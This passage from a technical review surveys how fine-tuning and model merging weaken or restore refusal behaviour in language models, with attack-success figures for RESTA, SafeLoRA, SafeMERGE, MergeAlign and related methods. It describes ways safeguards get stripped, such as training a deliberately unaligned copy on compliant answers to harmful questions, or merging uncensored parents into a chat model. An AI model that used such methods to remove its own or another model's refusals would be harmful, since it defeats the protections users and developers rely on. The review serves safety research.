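That was enough for most of the tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on science lowered its average on five general tests by 25.5 points, from 81.0 to 55.5. Subspace Tuning lowered it by only one or two points and gave slightly higher accuracy on science (80.1% against 77.6%). In a training sequence of finance, pathology and science, ordinary training on finance cut accuracy on the other two by 28 and 18 points, while Subspace Tuning preserved much more of it.

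Restricting the updates also helped with merging. When Chavan and colleagues trained separate experts this way and added their task vectors, the experts interfered with each other much less than ordinary ones did. A developer can therefore use the same restriction when training in sequence or when training separate experts to merge.

Whether Subspace Tuning would protect refusal depends on which directions in the weights refusal relies on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their safety adapters lost some of their effect without the parts that overlapped with a model's 64 strongest directions. This is mildly encouraging, because Subspace Tuning confines new training to the weak directions. But if refusal also relies on those, the training could still damage it.

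## Mixing the original aligned model back in after fine-tuning

The merges described so far added skills or combined several models. Merging can also repair alignment after fine-tuning. A developer fine-tunes an aligned model as usual, accepting that its refusals may weaken, then mixes in weights from a safer model. This doesn't change the training, so it works even when someone else did the fine-tuning.

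Most of these repairs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in their papers' own tests, with little loss of skill. It is often unclear how much of this improvement comes from the merging. Some of the formulas mainly shrink the fine-tuning update, and gentler training might do the same.

### Averaging with the original

The simplest repair comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from:

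θ(merged) = (1 − λ)θ(aligned) + λθ(fine-tuned)

They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on three aligned models for four tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. For each model and task, they tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on held-out examples, without considering safety.

The table shows the ASR, in percent, on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote. A safety classifier judged the answers, and each figure is the mean of three training runs. The original models scored 1.2% (Llama), 0.0% (Gemma) and 9.1% (Qwen).

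| Task | Llama-3-8B: fine-tuned | Averaged | Gemma-2-2B: fine-tuned | Averaged | Qwen2.5-7B: fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical answers | 38.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Averaging lowered the mean ASR across all twelve combinations from 10.1% to 5.2%, compared with 3.4% for the original models. This reversed about three-quarters of the increase from fine-tuning, though much of the improvement came from one very bad case, Llama's medical training.

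The averaged model scored higher on the task than the fine-tuned one in nine of the twelve combinations. Llama's reasoning score, for example, rose from 61.3 to 67.8 with fine-tuning and then to 69.2 with averaging. Averaging also restored most of Llama's ability to follow detailed instructions, which the reasoning and medical training had damaged.

However, choosing λ by task score alone is risky. On Llama's medical task, Farn and colleagues also tried merging with DARE and with SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. The task scores were close (0.574 for plain averaging, 0.576 for DARE and 0.579 for SLERP), but the ASR was 4.1% for averaging, 23.4% for DARE and 24.3% for SLERP. DARE keeps the expected size of the update the same, so at equal λ it should behave much like plain averaging. A larger λ probably scored better for DARE on the held-out task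 examples, and the procedure didn't check how that affected refusal.

### Why averaging is only a smaller update

Rearranging the formula shows what averaging does. Let τ be the task vector, θ(fine-tuned) − θ(aligned). Then

(1 − λ)θ(aligned) + λθ(fine-tuned)
= θ(aligned) + λ[θ(fine-tuned) − θ(aligned)]
= θ(aligned) + λτ

Averaging the original aligned model with the fine-tuned model, with weight λ on the fine-tuned one, is identical to adding λ times the task vector (the change made by fine-tuning) to the original. Averaging therefore only shrinks that change and adds no new safety information.

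Averaging is even simpler with LoRA, because it only multiplies the adapter's update, (α/r)BA, by λ. Farn and colleagues used α = 16 and r = 8, so their multiplier α/r was 2, and averaging at λ = 0.5 has the same effect as lowering it to 1. A developer could do that by editing one number in the adapter's settings, and the adapter would stay removable.

Shrinking the fine-tuning update can help safety more than it hurts the skill if a small fraction of the update provides most of the skill and refusal fails only at a larger fraction, but real models aren't guaranteed to behave this way.

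Gentler training shrinks the update too. In the plainest form of training, each step moves the weights by −η times a gradient g, where η is the learning rate, so after n steps

τ = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Halving the learning rate, stopping halfway, and averaging at λ = 0.5 produce different models because the gradients change during fine-tuning. If the gradients hardly changed, all three methods would give roughly the same update, τ/2. Only an experiment can show which method is safest at a given task score.

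### Adding a safety vector: RESTA

An earlier repair does bring in something new. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which leaves the task update at full strength and adds a second vector meant to represent safety. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers, until it stops refusing.
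2. Subtract the copy from the aligned model to get the safety vector, δ = θ(aligned) − θ(unaligned copy).
3. Add part of that vector to the fine-tuned model: θ(repaired) = θ(fine-tuned) + γδ.

The experiments used 100 harmful questions and γ = 0.5. Subtracting the raw pre-trained model from the aligned model would have been easier, but the difference would also include everything the model learned about being a helpful assistant.

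In the two-weight example, the aligned model is at (2, 1) and fine-tuning moves it to (2.5, 0.2). Suppose the unaligned copy ends up at (2, −0.2). The safety vector is then (0, 1.2), and adding half of it to the fine-tuned model gives (2.5, 0.8), which keeps the whole skill and still refuses. Averaging the aligned and fine-tuned models can't reach that point for any λ. Real safety vectors are unlikely to isolate refusal this well, since fine-tuning on 100 examples changes other things too.

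Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on everyday instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on school maths. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of their own set of 550 harmful questions. Averaged over the five tasks, LoRA training raised this rate to 33.6%, and RESTA then lowered it to 13.2%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 22.2%, and RESTA lowered it to 4.7%.

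The 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from that same set, so that set isn't an independent test. But the vector also lowered the average rate on three other sets of harmful requests, from 18.6% to 6.2% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.6% with full fine-tuning.

The LoRA models kept most of their gains from fine-tuning. The maths score stayed at 26.4, up from 22.7 before fine-tuning. The code score fell from 15.9 to 14.6, losing more than a quarter of its gain over the original 11.6.

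Adding too much of a separate safety vector can overcorrect the model. If fine-tuning moved the model by −cδ along the safety direction, adding γδ leaves it at (γ − c)δ from where it started, which overshoots whenever γ is larger than c. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, tested an extreme case by applying RESTA to Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, whose refusals were still intact. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 66.3%, and the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak rose from 24.0% to 39.8%.

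The overshoot should be smaller when a developer repairs a damaged model, because the starting model is different. But Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They also used the same γ for a Hindi model that was unsafe 21% of the time and a code model that was unsafe 46% of the time, and one value is unlikely to suit both.

### Combining domain and alignment vectors: MergeAlign

Some specialised models have never had alignment training, so there is no lost safety to restore. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed MergeAlign. It measures two vectors from the same raw pre-trained model θ and adds both:

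θ(merged) = θ + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

θ + τ(alignment) is the aligned chat model, so this method adds the domain vector to the chat model at full strength. It is the same as Morrison and colleagues' merge with ω = 1. The merge keeps the whole domain update, so a smaller update can't explain the result. Thakkar and colleagues found that weights below 1 did worse.

The medicine and finance models are public models built on Llama-3-8B, and the aligned model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each task score in the table is an average over five tests, and "safe" is the percentage of safe answers to 3,021 BeaverTails prompts.

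| Model | Medicine: task score | Safe | Finance: task score | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pre-trained | 51.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Domain model | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Aligned chat model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Merged | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

A second set of 659 hostile prompts showed a larger effect, with the medical model's safe answers rising from 29.7% to 98.3%.

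The task averages obscure losses on individual tasks. The merged finance model lost 6.8 points on conversational questions about finance and 5.4 on identifying names, but a gain of 8.8 on sentiment in financial news offset these losses in the average. A company that needed the first two skills would not consider the losses negligible.

Thakkar and colleagues also tried giving the medical model its own preference training, which brought it to 81.5% safe with LoRA and 89.6% with full fine-tuning. Comparing these results with the merged model is uneven, because their LoRA runs used 7,000 examples, while the merged model inherited all the alignment work that Meta put into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It probably inherited that model's excessive caution too, but Thakkar and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

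Merging made a code model built on Qwen2.5 safer with little loss of skill, but it made the corresponding maths model less safe and worse at maths. Randomly dropping half of the weight changes before merging, as in DARE, helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

### Projecting the update: SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA, the older method that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared with their own, edits the adapter itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, also use the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version as a guide to the safe directions. For each weight matrix they compute

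V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

The raw pre-trained model usually serves as the unaligned one. They then use V to transform the adapter's update ΔW:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, and ΔW becomes CΔW

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The method does this only where ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, meaning that their cosine similarity is below a threshold t. Elsewhere the update stays as it was.

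Hsu and colleagues describe this as a fast approximation to a projection, which would keep the part of the update inside the safe directions and remove the rest. The exact projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. But if V is square and has full rank, as the difference between two fully trained matrices normally does, this formula equals the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged.

The fast version also rescales the update. Along V's strongest direction, it multiplies the update by ‖V‖ divided by V's stable rank, and along every other direction by less. Suppose V has 4,096 rows and columns, entries typically around 0.001, and a stable rank of 40. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1 and the multiplier is about 0.1. The update would lose about 90% of its size even along the strongest direction, so with numbers like these SafeLoRA nearly deletes the update wherever it applies this projection.

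Hsu and colleagues' results fit this reading. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples, which raised the ASR from 3.03% to 95.8%. Transforming every adapted matrix brought the ASR back to 3.03% and returned a score for general chat quality to 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. Discarding the adapter would have had the same effect, and in this case would have lost no useful skill.

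A second, more informative experiment mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. At t = 0.35, SafeLoRA changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The ASR fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score dropped from 50.7 to 49.8 (it was 34 before fine-tuning). Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its matrices, which halved its ASR from 20.6% to 10.3%. Choosing the right matrices evidently matters. Testing whether the transformation also matters would require deleting the update in those same matrices and comparing the results.

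### SafeLoRA after three tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their sequential experiment. They took the saved adapters from three of the six task orders and merged them again one by one, transforming each adapter's update wherever its similarity was at most 0.5. They did not retrain the adapters, so the second and third had been trained on a model without the repair.

On Llama, SafeLoRA reduced the mean attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original model's 5.8%. It also raised refusals of hard harmless prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call this a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, which it is for users, but the original model refused 72.4% of those prompts. SafeLoRA moved Llama 55% of the way back to the original on harmful requests and 53% on harmless ones, which is roughly what removing part of the fine-tuning would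 do.

On Mistral the same threshold did nothing useful. The mean ASR was 72.4% with SafeLoRA and 69.6% without it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold for one task order:

| Threshold | Mistral's ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 (every matrix) | 50.4% |
| Original model | 52.1% |

The method barely worked at values up to 0.5, and at 1.0 the model was practically back at its starting point. Task scores were not measured after the repair, so it is unknown whether any of the three skills survived at 1.0. Changing only the ten matrices with the lowest similarity hardly helped either model (74.7% on Mistral and 36.5% on Llama).

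A threshold tuned for each model could well have done better. But 0.35 had been enough for Llama-2 after one task, so a developer can't assume a value that works on one model will work on another.

### Merging only the layers that stray: SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, kept SafeLoRA's test for finding suspicious layers and replaced the transformation with a merge. They first train a separate safety adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Then, for each layer:

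1. Compute the similarity between the task adapter's update ΔW(task) and CΔW(task), as in SafeLoRA.
2. If it is at or above the threshold t, keep the task update unchanged.
3. If it is below t, use wΔW(task) + (1 − w)ΔW(safety) instead.

The method worked best with thresholds of 0.65 to 0.75 and w around 0.7 or 0.8, so it keeps most of the task update even in the layers it changes. It changed 28 of 64 adapted matrices on Llama-2 and 34 of 56 on the Qwen models.

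Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5) on school maths and on questions about medical research, then compared several ways to repair their safety. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. The "Unsafe answers" figures cover both tasks and come from a test that uses direct harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Maths score | Medical score |
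|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2 | 52.4 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 23.2 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 12.0 | 63.5 | 77.2 |
| RESTA | 13.4 | 54.0 | 70.7 |
| Merging with the original | 14.1 | 59.5 | 74.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 16.4 | 64.1 | 77.9 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9 | 64.2 | 77.8 |

SafeMERGE was the safest method on average and fully kept the skills. Its models ended up safer than the originals. The safety adapter adds refusals that the originals never had, so part of the gain comes from ordinary safety training. Mixing safety examples into the task data, a form of replay, also kept the skills and brought safety back to about its original level.

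RESTA did far worse here than in its original paper, losing most of what the models had learned. Djuhera and colleagues had to rebuild its safety vector from other harmful data because the original set was unavailable. Their version of Farn and colleagues' averaging is also doubtful. Their formula adds half of the original model to the whole fine-tuned model, so the coefficients sum to 1.5 and the result isn't an average. They also fixed the original model's coefficient at 0.5, whereas Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each task. The table is therefore weak evidence against plain averaging.

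The tuning also favours SafeMERGE a little. Djuhera and colleagues chose the settings for SafeMERGE and its rivals on the same tests that they report, but SafeMERGE has two settings that interact. For one case, Llama-3.1 on maths, they also tuned on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. The best threshold was again about 0.7, and the scores stayed about as good.

Other ways of choosing and merging layers were less reliable. Selecting layers by how far they had moved, instead of in which direction, cut Llama-3.1's maths score to 42.1, below the 73.8 it had before any fine-tuning. Merging with TIES removed Llama-2's entire gain on the medical questions.

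The largest gap is that they did not test over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. Their general benchmarks measure knowledge and instruction-following and are not designed to catch it. A safety adapter trained only on harmful requests could easily cause it.

### Would gentler training do as well?

None of these studies compares its repair with a lower learning rate or fewer training steps at equal task performance. This omission matters most for averaging, which only shrinks the fine-tuning update, and for SafeLoRA, which may largely do the same.

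Farn and colleagues came closest to comparing averaging with gentle training. They tested averaging against dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, and plotted safety against task score for several strengths of each. Averaging gave the better trade-off overall. But neither dropout nor weight decay is a good stand-in for gentle training, and both made Llama much less safe on the reasoning task. The attack success rate was 12.4% with ordinary training, 30.7% with weight decay and 36.0% with dropout, while the task scores were all about 67.8.

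They also stopped training early. They had planned three passes over the data, but noticed that the models did better earlier in training, and report most results after 500 steps, less than half of one pass. Averaging therefore helped even after fairly short training. But the averaged models usually scored higher on the task too, which suggests that 500 steps at that learning rate was still too much.

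An aside by Hsu and colleagues supports this. When they fine-tuned Llama-3 on Alpaca at a learning rate they considered appropriate, the ASR rose by only about 3%, so they left the experiment out of their results. There was little damage to repair at that rate. A higher rate did break refusal, but it also made the model much less useful. With Llama-2, however, five passes over the same data raised the ASR to 86.7% (on a loose measure that counts any answer without a refusal phrase), and SafeLoRA lowered it to 6.7%.

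A fair test would be to fine-tune the same model at several learning rates and training lengths, plot each version's ASR against its task score, and add the curve for different values of λ to the same plot. If the curves coincide, averaging gives the same trade-off as training less. It would still be useful, because a developer can try nine values of λ after one training run, while trying nine learning rates takes nine runs.

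Replay is a fairer comparison for RESTA and SafeMERGE than gentle training, because both methods add information about refusal that gentle training can't supply. Gentle training isn't an alternative to MergeAlign, because the domain models MergeAlign uses weren't aligned to begin with.

### What a repair needs

| Repair | Needed besides the fine-tuned model | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | the aligned original | λ |
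| RESTA | the aligned original and a deliberately unaligned copy | γ |
| MergeAlign | the raw pre-trained model and an aligned one | none at full strength |
| SafeLoRA | an aligned and an unaligned model | t |
| SafeMERGE | the same two, and a safety adapter | t and w |

Some developers can't meet these requirements. Companies don't always publish the raw version of a chat model, and customers who fine-tune through a company's online service usually can't access the weights. RESTA also requires the developer to build and store a harmful model. One such model that Djuhera and colleagues made gave unsafe answers to 94% of direct harmful requests.

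Like distillation, averaging pulls a model back towards the original, so it helps little if the original was as unsafe as Mistral.

### Repairing after every task

Except for the SafeLoRA runs on three tasks, these experiments repair a model only once, after one round of fine-tuning. Repeating the repair creates a problem, which is easy to see from the averaging formula.

Suppose a developer trains on a task, averages with the original model θ₀, trains on the next task and averages with θ₀ again. After three tasks the model is

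θ₀ + λ³τ₁ + λ²τ₂ + λτ₃

At λ = 0.5, after three tasks the model keeps an eighth of the first skill's update, a quarter of the second's and half of the third's. It stays close to the original however many tasks follow, but it steadily loses its older skills. If the updates are equally large, the total change never exceeds the size of one update.

Averaging with the previous model instead of the original gives

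θ₀ + λτ₁ + λτ₂ + λτ₃

All three skills now keep the same share, but the model drifts further from the original with every task. From the second task onwards, the model used as the safe reference has itself been fine-tuned, so if the first task weakened its refusals, later averaging can't restore them.

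## When one of the merged models is unsafe

Averaging a damaged model with its aligned original can restore refusals, but averaging a model with an unsafe one can remove them. People often merge models they didn't train, and *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public model hubs now host tens of thousands of merges. A downloaded adapter can also be unsafe, but a developer can unload it, whereas an unsafe model used in a merge becomes part of the merged weights.

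### A safe chat model and an unsafe specialist

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues gave the first clear account of this failure in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). Using public models, they merged the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH2-7B, a specialist in science and maths, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist. They measured safety as the share of safe answers to 1,733 harmful prompts, as judged by the safety model Llama Guard 2.

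Hammoud and colleagues merged each pair using TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP. All three methods need a setting for how much weight each model gets. They first used a grid search, which tries many settings, and kept the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. They also used EvoMM, an evolutionary search that builds a batch of merges, scores them on example questions and draws the next batch from settings close to the best. A fourth method, LM-Cocktail, averages the models and gives more weight to those that predict the example answers well.

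| Model | Mistral pair: safe | Science accuracy | Llama pair: safe | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, EvoMM on field questions | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, EvoMM on field questions | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
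| LM-Cocktail on field questions | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |

Every merge was less safe than its chat parent. With TIES and a grid search, the Mistral merge's safety score fell 70% of the way from its chat parent's score to its unsafe parent's. The Llama merge's score fell only 17% of the way, even though its specialist parent, OpenBioLLM, was the less safe of the two specialists. A parent's own safety score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reduce the safety of a merge.

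A merge can also be less safe than any of its parents. The Mistral merge made with TIES and EvoMM scored 61.6 on safety, below MAmmoTH2's 64.8. When Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, WizardMath, and used the same procedure, the merge scored 49.1, although its least safe parent scored 65.0.

The worst figures are partly due to a poor search, in which EvoMM used questions generated by the specialist models. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced these with 1,000 real biology questions, the Llama merge's safety rose from 79.8 to 89.7 and its accuracy improved slightly.

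The choice of which model to subtract may also matter. Hammoud and colleagues measured each specialist's task vector from the chat model. Write θ for the raw pre-trained model, a for the change from alignment training and s for the specialist's skill. The chat model is θ + a. If the specialist was trained directly from the raw model, it is θ + s, and its task vector is s − a. Adding that vector to the chat model at strength λ gives

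θ + a + λ(s − a) = θ + (1 − λ)a + λs

The merge then removes a fraction λ of the alignment training while adding the skill. Morrison et al. and Thakkar et al. both avoided this by subtracting the raw model instead.

### Choosing the weights with safety in mind

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat safety as one more skill when choosing the merging weights. It has four steps:

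1. An uncensored language model writes harmful questions.
2. All the parent models answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The method keeps one refusal for each question, chosen at random, and drops any question that no parent refuses.
3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
4. EvoMM or LM-Cocktail chooses the merging weights using both sets of examples, with 1,000 examples in each.

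For EvoMM, the score to maximise is

average log p(refusals) + α × average log p(field answers)

where p is the probability that the merged model gives to the sample answers. They set α to 0.3. Raising it to 1 lowered the Llama merge's safety from 96.0 to 88.9 and didn't improve its accuracy.

The table shows the share of safe answers with and without the safety examples.

| Merge | Field examples only | Field and safety examples | Safest parent |
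|---|---|---|---|
| Llama pair, TIES with EvoMM | 79.8 | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| Llama pair, LM-Cocktail | 92.6 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Mistral pair, TIES with EvoMM | 61.6 | 78.1 | 91.5 |
| Mistral pair, LM-Cocktail | 72.5 | 74.4 | 91.5 |
| Three models, TIES with EvoMM | 49.1 | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Three models, LM-Cocktail | 62.3 | 65.3 | 91.6 |

The remedy worked well on Llama, where the TIES merge came within two points of the chat model and still beat both parents on biology. On Mistral it recovered only about half of the loss. It also has a smaller advantage over the grid search, which reached 72.7 on Mistral and 89.3 on Llama without any safety examples.

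The method can only choose among possible merges, so if no setting gives a model that is both safe and skilled, better examples won't produce one. Hammoud and colleagues point out that it also needs at least one parent model that refuses reliably. They did not test over-refusal, and the safety examples contain no harmless requests to guard against it.

### Why ordinary merging methods can't prevent this

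*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules behind eight common merging methods, including TIES and DARE. None gives refusal special treatment. Consensus task arithmetic keeps a change only where at least two tasks use it, so it could discard a change that serves refusal alone. Fisher merging and RegMean use example data, but they are designed to preserve whatever each parent model does on its examples, good or bad.

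Suppose alignment training raised a weight by 0.4 in one parent, and training to remove refusals lowered the same weight by 0.9 in another. The changes sum to −0.5, so TIES picks the negative sign, keeps the −0.9 and discards the +0.4. If the sizes were reversed, TIES would keep the alignment change instead.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale. The refusal copy had far more training data, and its changes were four to five times larger in every layer. Its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. After merging with any of four methods, the model refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0% for the refusal copy, but its grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

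Refusal's advantage depended partly on the amount of training data, not on refusal being more important. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of data, DARE with TIES favoured grading instead. Grading accuracy recovered slightly, to 20.0%, and refusals fell to 29.2%, from 77.0% in the new refusal copy. The other three methods still favoured refusal, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also covered only one pair of skills on a very small model.

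If merging methods treat weight changes the same regardless of their purpose, switching methods shouldn't help much against an unsafe parent model. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested this by merging uncensored models into three chat models at five strengths (λ). They used 400 plain harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for task arithmetic. At λ = 1, the merge is the uncensored model.

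| Chat model | Original | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

Linear averaging, TIES and DARE with TIES gave figures within 3.5 points of one another at each strength of the unsafe parent. That strength affected the figures far more than the choice of method did.

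These results are less alarming than those of Hammoud and colleagues, because merging in a small share of an unsafe model did fairly little harm. At λ = 0.4, Llama had moved only about a fifth of the way towards its uncensored version.

However, merging an ordinary maths skill into Mistral at full strength raised its ASR to 65.2%, the same as the uncensored model's. Screening out uncensored parents is sensible, but it would not have prevented this increase. The same kind of skill lowered the ASR on Qwen and Llama, though Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute most of that drop to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

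### A parent that was never aligned

A raw pre-trained model is a milder case, because nobody has trained it to comply with harmful requests. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged each such model with its own chat version to improve calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

Alignment training often makes models overconfident. On a hard knowledge test, Gemma-3-12B's calibration error was 0.02 before alignment and 0.53 after. Merging the two versions in equal parts gave an error of 0.27 and an accuracy of 44.1%, compared with 39.8% for the aligned version.

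Safety declined much more quickly. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and measured toxicity with ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer.

| Weight of the chat model | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
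| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 |
| 0 (raw model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |

With only 10% of the raw model mixed in, Gemma lost about two-thirds of the safety it had gained from alignment, and Qwen lost all of its gain. Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as before.

The exact scores are somewhat suspect. Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 as the weight rose from 0 to 0.5, while its other abilities changed a great deal. That could be the floor of the test, which a model might reach by giving the same answer to nearly every question. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusal, so the scores can't show how many harmful requests the merged models would accept.

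Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that the merges add no new risk because the raw model, which they call the "safety floor", is already public and any merge with it is at least as safe. The argument is somewhat convincing for misuse by outsiders, who can download the raw model anyway. It is weak for a company choosing which model to give its users, because those users would otherwise get the chat model, which scored 28 points higher than the safest Gemma merge.

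A merge can be less safe than the raw model. All nine Qwen merges scored below the raw model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. That gap may be noise, but Hammoud and colleagues found merges that fell much further below their least safe parent. Even a merge that is no more toxic than the raw model can be more dangerous, because a model that follows instructions better is more useful to someone with bad intentions. At a weight of 0.9, the Gemma merge followed 76% of detailed instructions, while the raw model followed 19%. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier advise thorough safety testing before deploying such a merge.

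### LED-Merging: keeping the skills on separate weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to protect safety by finding the weights that matter for each ability. The method has three steps, applied to task vectors measured from the raw model:

1. Location: score every weight by its value times the gradient of the loss on sample questions, ignoring the sign. A high score means that a small relative change to the weight would affect the answers strongly.
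2. Election: for each ability, keep only weights that score highly in both the raw model and the fine-tuned one.
3. Disjoint merging: drop any weight that more than one ability has claimed. Such weights keep their raw values.

This uses a change's effect on behaviour instead of its size, and the sample questions can include safety questions. The table gives percentages for a merge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a maths model and a code model.

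| Model | ASR | School maths | Python problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths model | 42.0 | 79.0 | – |
| Code model | 61.3 | – | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging kept all of the chat model's safety on this test, answering 79.3% of harmful requests safely compared with the chat model's 78.5%. But its maths score was only 66% of the specialist's, compared with the 95% preservation of utility claimed in the paper's abstract. Model Stock, an older method with no special treatment of safety, was about as safe on these requests and slightly better at both skills. LED-Merging did better on a second safety test, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.4% compared with Model Stock's 17.8%.

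On Mistral, the merge's ASR fell to 16.0%, compared with 54.8% for the chat model and 46.0% for the maths model. But the merge scored only 50.3 on school maths, about the same as the chat model's 50.2, while the maths model scored 75.4. Without the third step, the merge scored 72.9 on maths but complied with 63.0% of harmful requests. Separating the weights seems to have protected Mistral largely by leaving out the maths skill. It is less clear why the merge became so much safer than both parents. Over-refusal could explain part of it, but Ma, Liu and colleagues did not test for that.

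### CoMerge: learning from a bad merge

In *CoMerge*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a failed merge's answers as examples of what to avoid. They start with five experts, in safety, instruction following, maths, coding and multilingual tasks, and keep only the largest 10% of changes in each task vector. For 1,000 prompts from each expert's training data, they collect the expert's answer and the answer from a plain task-arithmetic merge. They then apply DPO, with the expert's answer as preferred and the merge's as rejected.

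The training keeps the experts' changes fixed and adjusts only how much weight each expert's changes get in each part of the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 289 parts and five experts, it adjusts 1,445 numbers.

Zheng and colleagues normalise scores as in MergeBench, by dividing the merged model's score by the expert's. The table shows the percentage of the safety expert's score that each merge kept. The score averages four tests, including XSTest with its harmless prompts, so over-refusal affects it to some extent.

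| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.4 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 99.2 | 96.7 | 89.7 |
| TIES | 97.9 | 97.1 | 90.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 97.1 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| CoMerge | 103.4 | 98.0 | 90.0 |

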